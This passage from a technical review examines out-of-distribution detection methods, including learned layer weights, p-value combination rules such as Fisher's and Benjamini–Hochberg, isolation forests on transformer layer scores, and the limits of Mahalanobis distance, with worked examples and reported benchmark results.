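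The weights depend on the OOD images in a specific way. Suppose the layer scores are Gaussian, with the same covariance matrix $R$ for ID and OOD inputs, and the OOD averages are lower by a vector $\delta$ with one entry per layer. The best weights are then

$$\alpha = R^{-1}\delta$$

Held-out ID images are enough to estimate $R$, but estimating $\delta$, the drop in each layer's score on OOD inputs, requires OOD images. Fitting the weights therefore assumes that future OOD inputs will lower the layer scores in roughly the same proportions as the OOD validation images do.

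For example, two independent layer scores might each have a standard deviation of 1, with validation OOD images scoring 2.5 lower than familiar images at the first layer and no lower at the second. The fit would then give the second layer a weight of zero. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector would catch 80% of inputs like the validation images, but only 5% of inputs that score 2.5 lower at the second layer instead. With equal weights, it would catch 55% of either kind.

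Lee and colleagues point out that the fit gives ineffective layers weights near zero, which protects the sum from their noise. This helps only while those layers remain ineffective, and a layer that doesn't help detect the unfamiliar images used for validation may be the one that responds to another kind of anomaly.

### Adversarial images as stand-ins

Lee and colleagues recognised that OOD validation images might not be available and tried a substitute. They made adversarial images from ID ones with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They then used these in place of OOD images to tune the detector. The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR, first with real OOD images for tuning and then with adversarial ones:

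| Network and ID data | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% / 89.6% | 95.0% / 94.9% | 97.2% / 97.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5% / 62.2% | 86.6% / 87.2% | 91.4% / 91.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% / 75.8% | 97.1% / 95.5% | 98.9% / 98.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% / 41.9% | 90.9% / 70.3% | 90.9% / 56.6% |

For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house-number images that the detector accepted rose from 8% to 58% when it was tuned on the substitute instead of OOD images. The network had not changed, so its layers still held the information needed to reject most of these images, but the new tuning did not make use of it. In several other cases the detector worked almost as well with the substitute, but an operator without OOD images cannot tell whether it will.

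The drop may not come from the layer weights alone, because the same validation images also set the size of the small change the detector makes to each input. The detector still did much better than plain softmax confidence, which had a TNR of 20.3% with that ResNet on house numbers.

Lee and colleagues also say that their detector, tuned on adversarial images, outperforms ODIN tuned on real OOD images. It does so in 15 of their 18 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data. The three exceptions are all CIFAR networks tested on house numbers, including the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

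### How the weights change with the validation data

Krumpl and colleagues tested more directly whether learned weights transfer. They fitted weights for the four blocks of a ResNet using one OOD dataset at a time, then ran each resulting detector on all the OOD test sets for that task. The weights favoured shallow blocks for some shifts in tissue slides, middle blocks for some in endoscopic video, and deeper blocks for ImageNet-1k. They also differed between SSB-hard and NINCO, although both are near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1k. Anthony and Kamnitsas had seen the same dependence on the type of shift on a smaller scale, with squares and rings on chest X-rays.

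The main comparison by Krumpl and colleagues includes the ensemble of Lee and colleagues, with weights tuned on OOD data. The table sets its average AUROC beside two detectors that need only ID data:

| ID data | Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | OOD-tuned ensemble | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, three tasks | 83.51% | 98.41% | 94.86% |
| Industrial, four tasks | 95.31% | 93.81% | 96.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.66% | 91.79% | 94.50% |
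| CIFAR-100 | 63.83% | 78.24% | 86.62% |
| ImageNet-1k | 89.83% | 54.41% | 89.96% |

The tuned ensemble beats every other detector in the comparison on medical images but is close to chance on ImageNet-1k. The ensemble includes the last block's score, so putting nearly all the weight on that score should have brought it close to the single layer's 89.83%.

Krumpl and colleagues fitted the weights using each benchmark's own validation procedure, so this contrast doesn't quite test whether weights transfer from medical images to photographs. The weights behind the 54.41% were fitted with OOD images chosen for ImageNet-1k, yet they still worked poorly on the ImageNet-1k test sets. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive such weights are to the validation data, and they advise caution with the ensemble's results.

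On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's AUROC was 93.0% for industrial images and 88.6% for handwritten digits, but only 57.2% for CIFAR-10. One would expect this pattern if the fit gave early blocks so much weight that they dominated the sum.

Learned weights are still useful when the operator knows which unfamiliar inputs to expect. For example, a food-processing plant with photographs of the plastic and metal fragments found on its conveyor can get close to the right $\delta$, at least for those fragments.

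### Turning layer scores into p-values

A statistical test avoids the need for $\delta$ by asking how unusual a score would be for an ID input. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, both start by converting each layer score into a p-value. With $n$ held-out ID images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a score $S_\ell$ that is higher for more familiar inputs, the version that Magesh and colleagues use is

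$$p_\ell(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_\ell(x_i) \le S_\ell(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where # counts the held-out images that score no higher than the input. If 19 of 999 held-out images do so, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. For a new ID input, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, apart from the small steps caused by counting. Flagging inputs with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore gives a false alarm rate of about 5%, and at one layer this is the same as setting the usual threshold.

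P-values are useful when combining several layers because a p-value of 0.02 means the same at a layer with 64 channels as at one with 2,048, and the same for a cosine as for a Mahalanobis distance. Standardising scores matches only their mean and standard deviation across layers, while p-values match the whole distribution.

An input that scores slightly below all 999 held-out images and one that scores far below them both get 0.001, so this value doesn't show how far below the held-out images an input falls. With few held-out images, this can hide a strong signal from one layer.

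### Why one low p-value is not enough

The obvious rule is to flag an input if its p-value is below 0.05 at any layer. Like separate thresholds for the branches of a network, this lets false alarms add up. Li and colleagues give the chance of at least one, with $m$ independent layers and a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ at each, as

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

If each layer independently rejects 5% of ordinary images, a detector that rejects an image whenever any layer does would reject 18.5% of ordinary images with four layers and 60% with 18.

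Dependence between layers normally lowers this rate, to as little as 5% if all the layers rank every input identically, but an operator cannot calculate the size of the reduction from the formula.

The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of layers, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the layers' scores depend on each other. With four layers, an input is flagged only if its p-value is 0.0125 or less in at least one layer. An input with a p-value of 0.02 at every layer would not be flagged.

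### Fisher's method with four layers

Fisher's method adds up the evidence from all the layers. Its statistic is

$$F = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \ln p_\ell$$

Small p-values make $F$ large. For an ID input, each term $-2\ln p_\ell$ follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. If the layers are independent, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With four independent layers, the sum has 8 degrees of freedom, and 5% of ID inputs exceed a cut-off of 15.51.

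An input with a p-value of 0.1 at all four layers has $F = 18.4$, so the method flags it, although no single layer's p-value would be low enough to flag it alone. An input with p-values of 0.01 at one layer and 0.5 at the other three has $F = 13.4$, so the method does not flag it.

The cut-off is wrong if the layers depend on one another. In the extreme case all four p-values are the same number $p$, and the statistic becomes $-8\ln p$. This exceeds 15.51 whenever

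$$p < e^{-15.51/8} = 0.144$$

An ID input has a p-value below 0.144 with a probability of 14.4%, so the actual false alarm rate is 14.4% instead of the nominal 5%. This happens because Fisher's method counts the same evidence four times. The error grows with the number of layers, and for 18 identical layers the false alarm rate would be about 24%.

### Calibrating the combined statistic

The operator can replace the chi-square cut-off with the value of $F$ that 5% of a second set of held-out ID images exceed. For four identical layers, this value is about $-8\ln 0.05 = 24.0$ instead of 15.51, which brings the false alarm rate back to 5%. The operator doesn't need to know how the layers depend on one another, because the $F$ values of the held-out images already reflect that dependence.

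According to Magesh and colleagues, *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) takes a similar approach for convolutional networks, combining the layer statistics into one score and then computing an empirical p-value for that score.

Calibration works for any way of combining the scores, including the rule that failed above. For example, an operator can take the smallest of the four p-values as the score and choose the cut-off that 5% of held-out images fall below. Rules calibrated this way all have the same false alarm rate and differ only in which OOD inputs they catch.

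The accuracy of the cut-off depends on the held-out sample. If the cut-off for a continuous score is set to give a 5% false-alarm rate, the actual rate varies from one sample to another with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for 100 held-out images and 0.7 points for 1,000. Magesh and colleagues stress that the usual guarantee for such p-values covers the average over all possible held-out sets, not the particular set an operator has. Their procedure lowers the cut-offs so that the guarantee holds, with high probability, for the set in use.

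Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, derive a related result for any outlier detector. It caps the false alarm rate at every threshold, with a chosen level of confidence. They note that stronger guarantees sometimes reduce the share of outliers caught.

No comparable guarantee exists for missed OOD inputs. Magesh and colleagues point out that such a guarantee would require prior information about which OOD distributions are possible. Held-out ID images can be used to set a detector's false alarm rate, but not to measure how many OOD inputs it misses.

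### Other ways of combining p-values

Li and colleagues call their framework MLOD and pair it with five combination rules. Besides Fisher's method, these are:

- **Benjamini–Hochberg.** Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and flag the input if, for any $k$, the $k$-th is at most $k\alpha/m$. For four layers the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05.
- **Adaptive Benjamini–Hochberg.** Estimate how many layers look ordinary and use that number in place of $m$.
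- **Benjamini–Yekutieli.** Divide the Benjamini–Hochberg limits by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is 2.08 for four layers. This keeps false alarms below $\alpha$ under any dependence.
- **Cauchy combination.** Compute $T=\sum_\ell w_\ell \tan\big((0.5-p_\ell)\pi\big)$, with weights that sum to 1, and flag the input if $T$ exceeds the matching cut-off of a Cauchy distribution. The tangent grows so fast near $p=0$ that one very small p-value can dominate the result.

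For four layers, a nominal rate of 5% and equal weights in the Cauchy rule, the actual false alarm rates are:

| Rule | Independent layers | Identical layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer below 0.05 | 18.5% | 5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5% | 5% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Fisher | 5% | 14.4% |
| Cauchy | 5% | 5% |

Fisher's method is the only one of the four proper rules that exceeds 5% in either extreme, so it has the most to gain from calibration. The rules also respond to different inputs. These are their decisions at the nominal cut-offs:

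| p-values at four layers | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli | Fisher | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Flag | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| 0.1 at every layer | Accept | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| 0.03 at every layer | Flag | Accept | Flag | Flag |

Fisher's method suits inputs that are slightly unusual at every depth, while the Benjamini–Hochberg and Cauchy rules suit inputs that are very unusual at a single depth. Adding scores and setting a separate threshold for each branch of a network involve the same trade-off. Choosing one of these rules still requires a guess about future OOD inputs, though a much less specific guess than the one encoded in a set of learned weights.

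Magesh and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two independent Gaussian scores, arranged here so that higher means less familiar. If OOD inputs raise one score by one standard deviation and lower the other by one, the sum does not change. At a 5% false alarm rate, a test on the sum then detects 5% of the OOD inputs, while the Benjamini–Hochberg rule detects 17%. If OOD inputs raise both scores by one standard deviation, the sum detects 41% and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule 32%.

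Magesh and colleagues build their own test on the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to avoid the worst case. The rule's standard guarantee requires that any dependence between scores take particular forms. Scores computed from the same input may not meet this condition, which is a second reason for their stricter cut-offs.

### What MLOD gained

Li and colleagues tested the rules on a ResNet-18, using the distance to the 50th-nearest training image as the layer score instead of the distance to a class average. The OOD data were house numbers, Textures and three sets of scenes. The table gives average FPR95 first and AUROC second:

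| Method | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 24.09% / 95.78% | 67.84% / 83.37% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 10.72% / 84.45% | 45.61% / 88.78% |
| Adaptive Benjamini–Hochberg | 10.30% / 84.47% | 42.79% / 89.04% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 10.64% / 84.33% | 45.48% / 87.89% |
| Fisher | 7.47% / 96.87% | 34.76% / 93.27% |
| Cauchy | 9.53% / 97.76% | 41.63% / 92.81% |

Fisher's method lowers the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 24.09% to 7.47%, which is the paper's main result. It lowers the FPR95 on all five OOD datasets. The AUROC rises by only 1.1 points.

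Some of these figures are inconsistent with each other. Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 20.7% and an AUROC of 65.3% for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule on CIFAR-10 with Textures. An FPR95 of 20.7% means that the detector rejects 79.3% of OOD images when it accepts 95% of ID images. At least 0.95 × 0.793, or 75%, of the pairs of one ID and one OOD image are then in the correct order, so the AUROC must be at least 75%.

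One possible explanation is that they applied the rules at their nominal cut-offs, where the detector accepted fewer than 95% of ID images. They describe the TPR as approximately 95% and give the chi-square cut-off for Fisher's method. If they used that cut-off on dependent layers, the detector rejected too many ID and OOD images, and the reported FPR95 is too low.

The AUROC of Fisher's method is the safer figure because it does not depend on a cut-off. It rises slightly on CIFAR-10 but by 9.9 points on CIFAR-100.

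The choice of OOD data also favours the method. None of the five datasets closely resembles CIFAR, and one is the resized version of LSUN, which has artefacts that an early layer could detect. These results do not show whether p-values help when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 serve as OOD data for each other, where adding layers has tended to worsen detection.

The gains were smaller with scores based on a classifier's output. Li and colleagues tested these scores on MSDNet, a network with five classifiers at increasing depths. With CIFAR-10 as ID, Fisher's method reduced the average FPR95 of softmax confidence from 50.2% to 48.8% and that of the energy score from 32.0% to 29.1%. On house numbers it made both scores worse, raising the FPR95 of the energy score from 34.1% to 40.0%.

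With CIFAR-100 as ID, combining the energy scores with Fisher's method worked better than using the best single depth, the fourth classifier. Averaged over eight OOD datasets, Fisher's method had an FPR95 of 50.8% and an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 57.1% and 85.3% for the fourth classifier alone. Identifying the fourth classifier as the best would have required OOD images, which Fisher's method does not use.

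### Text classifiers and the best single layer

In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin and colleagues (2024) measured how close a rule that uses only in-distribution (ID) examples can come to the best layer. They trained text classifiers with 2 to 150 classes, based on BERT and similar transformers, and tested them on more than 180 pairs of ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets in English, French, German and Spanish.

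One method computes a score for each text at every layer and treats the list of scores as a feature vector. An outlier detector, fitted only to the score lists of training texts, then tests whether a new text's list is unusual. The method does this separately for each class and keeps the result for the best-matching class.

The isolation forest, one of these outlier detectors, splits the training lists at random values of randomly chosen layers until each list is alone, and repeats this many times. Unusual lists tend to be isolated after only a few splits. Unlike a weighted sum, the forest can flag one text for its score at an early layer and another for its score at a late one.

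Darrin and colleagues compared this with an oracle that always uses the best layer, which requires knowledge of the OOD results. The AUROCs for three kinds of layer score were:

| Layer score | Last layer | Average of all layers | Isolation forest | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 74% | 94% | 95% |
| Cosine similarity to the closest training text | 92% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
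| Data depth, the centrality measure in TRUSTED | 66% | 84% | 89% | 90% |
| Overall | 84% | 84% | 92% | 94% |

Overall, the isolation forest closes eight points of the ten-point gap between the last layer and the oracle. Most of that improvement comes from data depth, which works badly at the last layer. The gap is only three points for Mahalanobis distance and five for cosine similarity, and the forest closes two points of each.

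Simply averaging the Mahalanobis scores across layers was much worse than using the last layer alone. The raw distances may have varied more at some layers than at others, which p-values or standardised scores would have corrected. Layer width cannot be the reason, because all layers of such a transformer have the same width.

Combining scores across layers can outperform the best single layer. Darrin and colleagues computed cosine similarity at each layer and used data depth to combine the scores, which gave an AUROC of 99%, two points above the best single layer. But the same aggregation rule applied to Mahalanobis scores gave about 82%, ten points below the last layer alone.

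The fitting used no OOD texts, but an operator without OOD results would have no reason to choose the best pairing over the bad one. The isolation forest is the safer choice because it outperformed the last layer alone with all three scores.

When Darrin and colleagues gave the isolation forest the scores for all layers and all classes at once, instead of keeping the classes separate, its overall AUROC fell from 92% to 83%.

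They found no such benefit for images. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR, the last layer was usually the best one, and aggregation did no better than using it alone. The oracle was only slightly better than the last layer, so a combination rule had almost no room to improve.

### Learning from the inputs in use

A detector can also collect its own OOD examples after deployment. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* presents DART, which receives unlabelled inputs in batches and keeps two averages at each layer, one for inputs it believes are ID and one for inputs it believes are OOD. It sorts the first batch by softmax confidence. After that, it scores each feature vector by its distances $d_{\text{ID}}$ and $d_{\text{OOD}}$ to the two averages:

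$$1-\frac{d_{\text{ID}}}{d_{\text{ID}}+d_{\text{OOD}}}$$

A score near 1 means the input is much closer to the ID average. DART splits each batch at the score that best separates it into two groups, updates the averages, and takes the mean of the scores over layers. It still weights every layer equally, but the direction it measures within each layer now depends on the OOD inputs that arrive.

On ImageNet, DART improved the AUROC by at least 5.1 points over the other detectors tested, and by at least 9.0 points when both ID and OOD images were corrupted. In the main tests, however, half of every batch was OOD. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, DART may split the ID images into two groups, because it always divides a batch in two. The initial sorting also relies on softmax confidence, so images that the classifier labels confidently but wrongly can be added to the wrong average. DART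 periodically checks whether its two averages have swapped, but this check also uses softmax confidence.

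## What distance to class averages cannot see

Reducing each input to a feature vector and each class to a mean discards some differences between inputs, whichever layers a detector uses.

### Arrangement lost in pooling

Average pooling reduces the 2-by-2 maps 4, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 to the same value, 1. If two images differ only in this way, any score computed from the averages is the same for both.

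The maximum or the standard deviation would distinguish these maps. When Hassan and colleagues added the standard deviation to the mean in Swin-B, FPR95 fell by 52 points on photographs of living species but by only 15 on the Places scenes.

A channel's mean, maximum and standard deviation still don't record position. For example, all three are the same for the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 4. With two channels, they don't show whether two patterns occurred together or in opposite corners. A later convolution may respond to that difference because it combines neighbouring positions before any pooling.

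*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in text, where a detector averages the vectors of all the tokens (words or word pieces). In its toy example, each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so Mahalanobis distance cannot separate the two groups.

Their remedy is attention pooling, a weighted average that favours tokens pointing in a learned direction $w$:

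$$\bar z = \sum_s a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta w^\top z_r}}$$

With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, nearly all the weight in an ID text goes to the token at (1, 1), and $w^\top\bar z$ is 1.93. In an OOD text, both tokens are at right angles to $w$, so $w^\top\bar z$ is 0. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the plain average.

On a model that summarises news articles, this method had an average FPR95 of 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance. Nearly all of the gain was on news articles from other sources, the OOD texts most like the training data. On a translation task, the improvement over the best earlier method was smaller, from 77.1% to 70.4%. The method also learns which directions to compare, so pooling may not account for the whole gain.

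### Classes with more than one cluster

The mean of a class's feature vectors can represent the class poorly, even if each vector describes its own image well. Suppose half of the vectors cluster around (−3, 0) and half around (3, 0), and each cluster has a variance of 1 in each direction. The class mean is (0, 0), where the density of training images is only about 2% of its value at a cluster centre.

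The class as a whole has a variance of 10 in the first channel and 1 in the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean is therefore 0.9 at each cluster centre and 0 at the nearly empty midpoint, so an input at the midpoint looks more typical than the training images do. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. If the clusters are at (6, 0) and (0, 6), the class mean is (3, 3). Each cluster centre then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the mean, while an input at (3, 3) has a similarity of 1.

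Dadalto and colleagues checked their class averages by showing that the mean and median nearly coincide in most of 20 channels, and that the mean is more central than any training vector. The class with clusters at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) would pass both checks, because its mean and median are zero in each channel and every line through the midpoint splits the class in half.

The comparison of means and medians also does not cover other classes or earlier layers, where a class of red and yellow cars might split into clusters by colour. A more direct test would fit several clusters to each class at each layer and check whether they describe held-out images better than a single mean.

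Distance to the class average can also miss unusual inputs when a class forms a single compact cluster. In a Gaussian class with 512 channels, squared distances from the mean are typically around 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A vector at the mean has a distance of 0, which is extremely unusual, but a detector that flags only large distances scores it as the most typical input possible.

### Estimating a covariance matrix

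Mahalanobis distance also needs a good estimate of the features' covariance matrix. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and it is at most $N-1$ when the matrix is estimated from $N$ images of one class. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) studies this estimation problem in ResNet-101, which has 2,048 penultimate channels, and describes 1,000 to 5,000 training images per class as typical.

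With 1,000 images, at least 1,049 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the matrix has no inverse. With 5,000 images it has one, but the estimates are still poor. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would range from about 0.13 to 2.7:

$$\left(1 \pm \sqrt{2048/5000}\right)^2$$

The distance divides by these variances, so some directions would get about 20 times the weight of others for no good reason. A matrix whose variances differ greatly is called ill-conditioned, and inverting it magnifies small errors. A tied covariance estimated from 50,000 images would narrow the range of variances to 0.64 to 1.45.

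Maciejewski and colleagues simulated the effect with Gaussian data in 2,000 dimensions. With 5,000 training points, the expected distance from the fitted mean is about 45 for the training points but 58 for new points from the same distribution. They conclude that a detector can recognise OOD inputs only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 training points, that limit falls to about 50. A threshold set on held-out images corrects for the higher average distance, but not for the extra spread.

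With the OOD data shifted by 8 units, the measure of separation rose from 39 with 5,000 training points to 154 with 50,000. This overstates the benefit of more training data because the measure is a t-statistic, which grows with the number of test points. Ten times as many test points would alone raise it from 39 to about 123. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, the AUROC would be about 71% with 5,000 training points, 75% with 50,000, and 76% if the covariance were known exactly. Most of the overlap in this example comes from the noise of 2,000 dimensions, which would remain even with a perfect covariance estimate.

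Estimation error harms detection much more when there are about as many images as channels. In another simulation, with two classes of 1,000 points each in 2,000 dimensions, the tied Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%.

Shrinkage, the correction that MM++ uses, reduces this problem. At a strength of 0.1, it narrows the range from 0.13–2.7 to 0.22–2.5 and gives every direction a positive variance, so the matrix has an inverse.

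Maciejewski and colleagues did not test shrinkage, but they compared simpler alternatives on a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. These are the AUROCs:

| ID data | OOD data | Straight-line distance | Variances only | Tied covariance | One covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
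| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

No version is best in every case, but the tied covariance is the worst on both near-OOD pairs. Estimation error probably doesn't explain this for the CIFAR-10 network, because its tied covariance is estimated from 50,000 images. A more likely explanation is that Mahalanobis distance gives great weight to directions with little variance, while Ren and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images differed from CIFAR-100 images mainly along directions with high variance.

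Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found further evidence for this in the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As they moved the covariance towards the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally, the model fitted the ID data less well but detected OOD images better. Shrinkage may therefore help partly by reducing the weight on low-variance directions, even where their variances are estimated accurately.

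### How much the class labels matter

Low-variance directions can also be the most useful. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, compared the usual distance to the nearest class with a label-free version that uses one mean and one covariance for the whole training set. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as OOD data, both had an AUROC of 93.92%.

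The algebra helps explain why. If class $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and makes up a share $q_k$ of the training set, the label-free covariance $\Sigma_0$ is the tied covariance plus the spread between the class means:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(\mu_k-\mu_0)(\mu_k-\mu_0)^\top$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the overall mean. The added term has rank at most $K-1$, so in coordinates that make $\Sigma$ the identity, the two distances can differ along at most $K-1$ directions. With ten classes and 512 channels, they can differ along up to nine directions, and the other 503 contribute equally to both. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a layer of 2,048 channels, they can differ along up to 999, so labels can make a larger difference.

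Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested which directions matter for classification and which for detection. A classifier that used only the nine directions with the most variance reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one that used only the remaining directions reached 20.5%. For detecting house numbers, the low-variance directions worked better, with an AUROC of 94.1% compared with 88.1% for the top nine. The directions differ slightly between the two tests because only the detection test subtracted the class means first. Still, the results suggest that the distance detects these images mostly through information that the classifier hardly uses.

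The labelled and label-free versions also performed almost equally when Kamoi and Kobayashi combined several layers, provided that they fitted the layer weights on the same OOD dataset as the test. With weights fitted on a different dataset, the AUROCs could differ widely:

| Network and ID data | Weights fitted on | Tested on | Distance to nearest class | Label-free distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
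| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 58.4% | 85.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | LSUN | 43.4% | 76.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | House numbers | 97.9% | 78.8% |

Neither version is consistently safer, and these differences depend on how well the weights transfer as well as on the labels.

These tests do not use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as OOD data for each other, and labels can matter in that case. Ren and colleagues tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the label-free distance from the distance to the class averages, and it improved detection of CIFAR-10 images for one of their CIFAR-100 networks.

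In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) compared all three distances on newer networks, with ImageNet-1k as the ID data. The relative distance beat the ordinary one in most cases, and the gains were largest for models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

Janiak and colleagues also repeated the test of directions and found that a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet worked best with mainly low-variance directions, which agrees with Kamoi and Kobayashi. Other models came close to their best results with only a few high-variance directions. The value of class labels therefore has to be tested on each network. It can also depend on the data, since PRISM's label-free residual worked best on medical images while its class distances worked best on ImageNet-1k.

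### New classes and harmless changes

An accurate distance can still flag inputs that differ from the training data in ways irrelevant to the task. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven things that can change between training and use: the type of scan, the body area, the viewing angle, image quality, the scanning procedure, the patient group, and the disease or structure in the image. The paper adopts the view that a change should count as OOD only if it affects something relevant to the task. For example, a new background should count as OOD for a classifier of scenes but not for a classifier of foreground objects.

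Distance to a class average cannot distinguish a known disease imaged on a new scanner from an unknown disease. In the earlier two-channel example, class $A$ has its mean at (4, 0), with variances of 4 and 0.25. Suppose a new scanner moves an image of a known disease to (4, 1), while an image of an unknown disease lands at (5, 0). Scaled by the variances, their squared distances from the mean are 4 and 0.25, so the detector would flag the known disease first. Lambert and colleagues found this problem in practice, where multi-layer Spectrum tended to score usable scans from another hospital as unfamiliar.

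The opposite error occurs when a new class produces features similar to those of a training class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. The training task did not require learning what separates cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

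Li, Lu and colleagues argue that such failures are built into the approach. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. They divide the resulting errors into two main parts.

Some errors arise because ID and OOD inputs have indistinguishable features. One way to measure this is to train a linear classifier on the penultimate features of both groups, which a real detector cannot do without OOD examples. Even this classifier made errors on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside ImageNet-1k. With the largest model, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points below a perfect score.

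The other part of the problem comes from irrelevant features. Using OOD images to choose the number of principal components for Mahalanobis distance raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best choice for one OOD dataset often failed on another. For a small vision transformer, the 32 components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and living species.

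They also give a one-dimensional example. ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data follow a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Distance from the true ID mean has an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating larger values as less familiar reaches 92.1%, even though it ignores the ID distribution.

The example also shows why distance is a reasonable choice when the OOD data are unknown. If the OOD mean were −2, the one-sided rule that treats larger values as less familiar would have an AUROC of 7.9%, while distance would stay at 85.5%. Averaged over the two cases, the one-sided rule does no better than chance.

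The limit that Li, Lu and colleagues call irreducible applies only to a linear classifier on the penultimate layer. A nonlinear method or an earlier layer might still separate in-distribution from OOD examples. A detector that uses several layers could therefore reduce this part of the error, but it would still have to determine which features matter without access to OOD examples.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, finds a similar gap in a different kind of feature, which records how a network's output vector changes when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with ID and OOD labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels closed the gap. In these settings, the features contained most of the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs, but it was hard to find without labels.

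Another response is to change how the network is trained. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that classifiers trained without constraints can lose the information that distinguishes OOD inputs, and cites work that limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input. Changing the training gives up the main convenience of a post-hoc detector, which is that it works on a network that has already been trained.

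### When the labels are ambiguous

Some apparent errors come from the test data. ImageNet-1k has a class called "honeycomb", and Textures, used as OOD data, has one called "honeycombed". Dadalto and colleagues found that an energy score accepted 108 of the honeycombed images as ID, while their curve method accepted only 20.

The ImageNet class consists mostly of natural honeycombs, while the Textures category also includes artificial patterns, so rejecting many of the Textures images is reasonable. But some of the 20 that the curve method accepted show real honeycombs, and these count as errors in the benchmark even though "honeycomb" would be a correct label. The same study found similar overlaps between striped textures and zebras or tigers, and between cobwebbed textures and spider webs.

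A mistake in building the benchmark can also make a good detector appear to fail. Balachandran examined a test on scanned documents in which Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.5%. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, but the network had trained on memos as one of its classes. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 93.7%.

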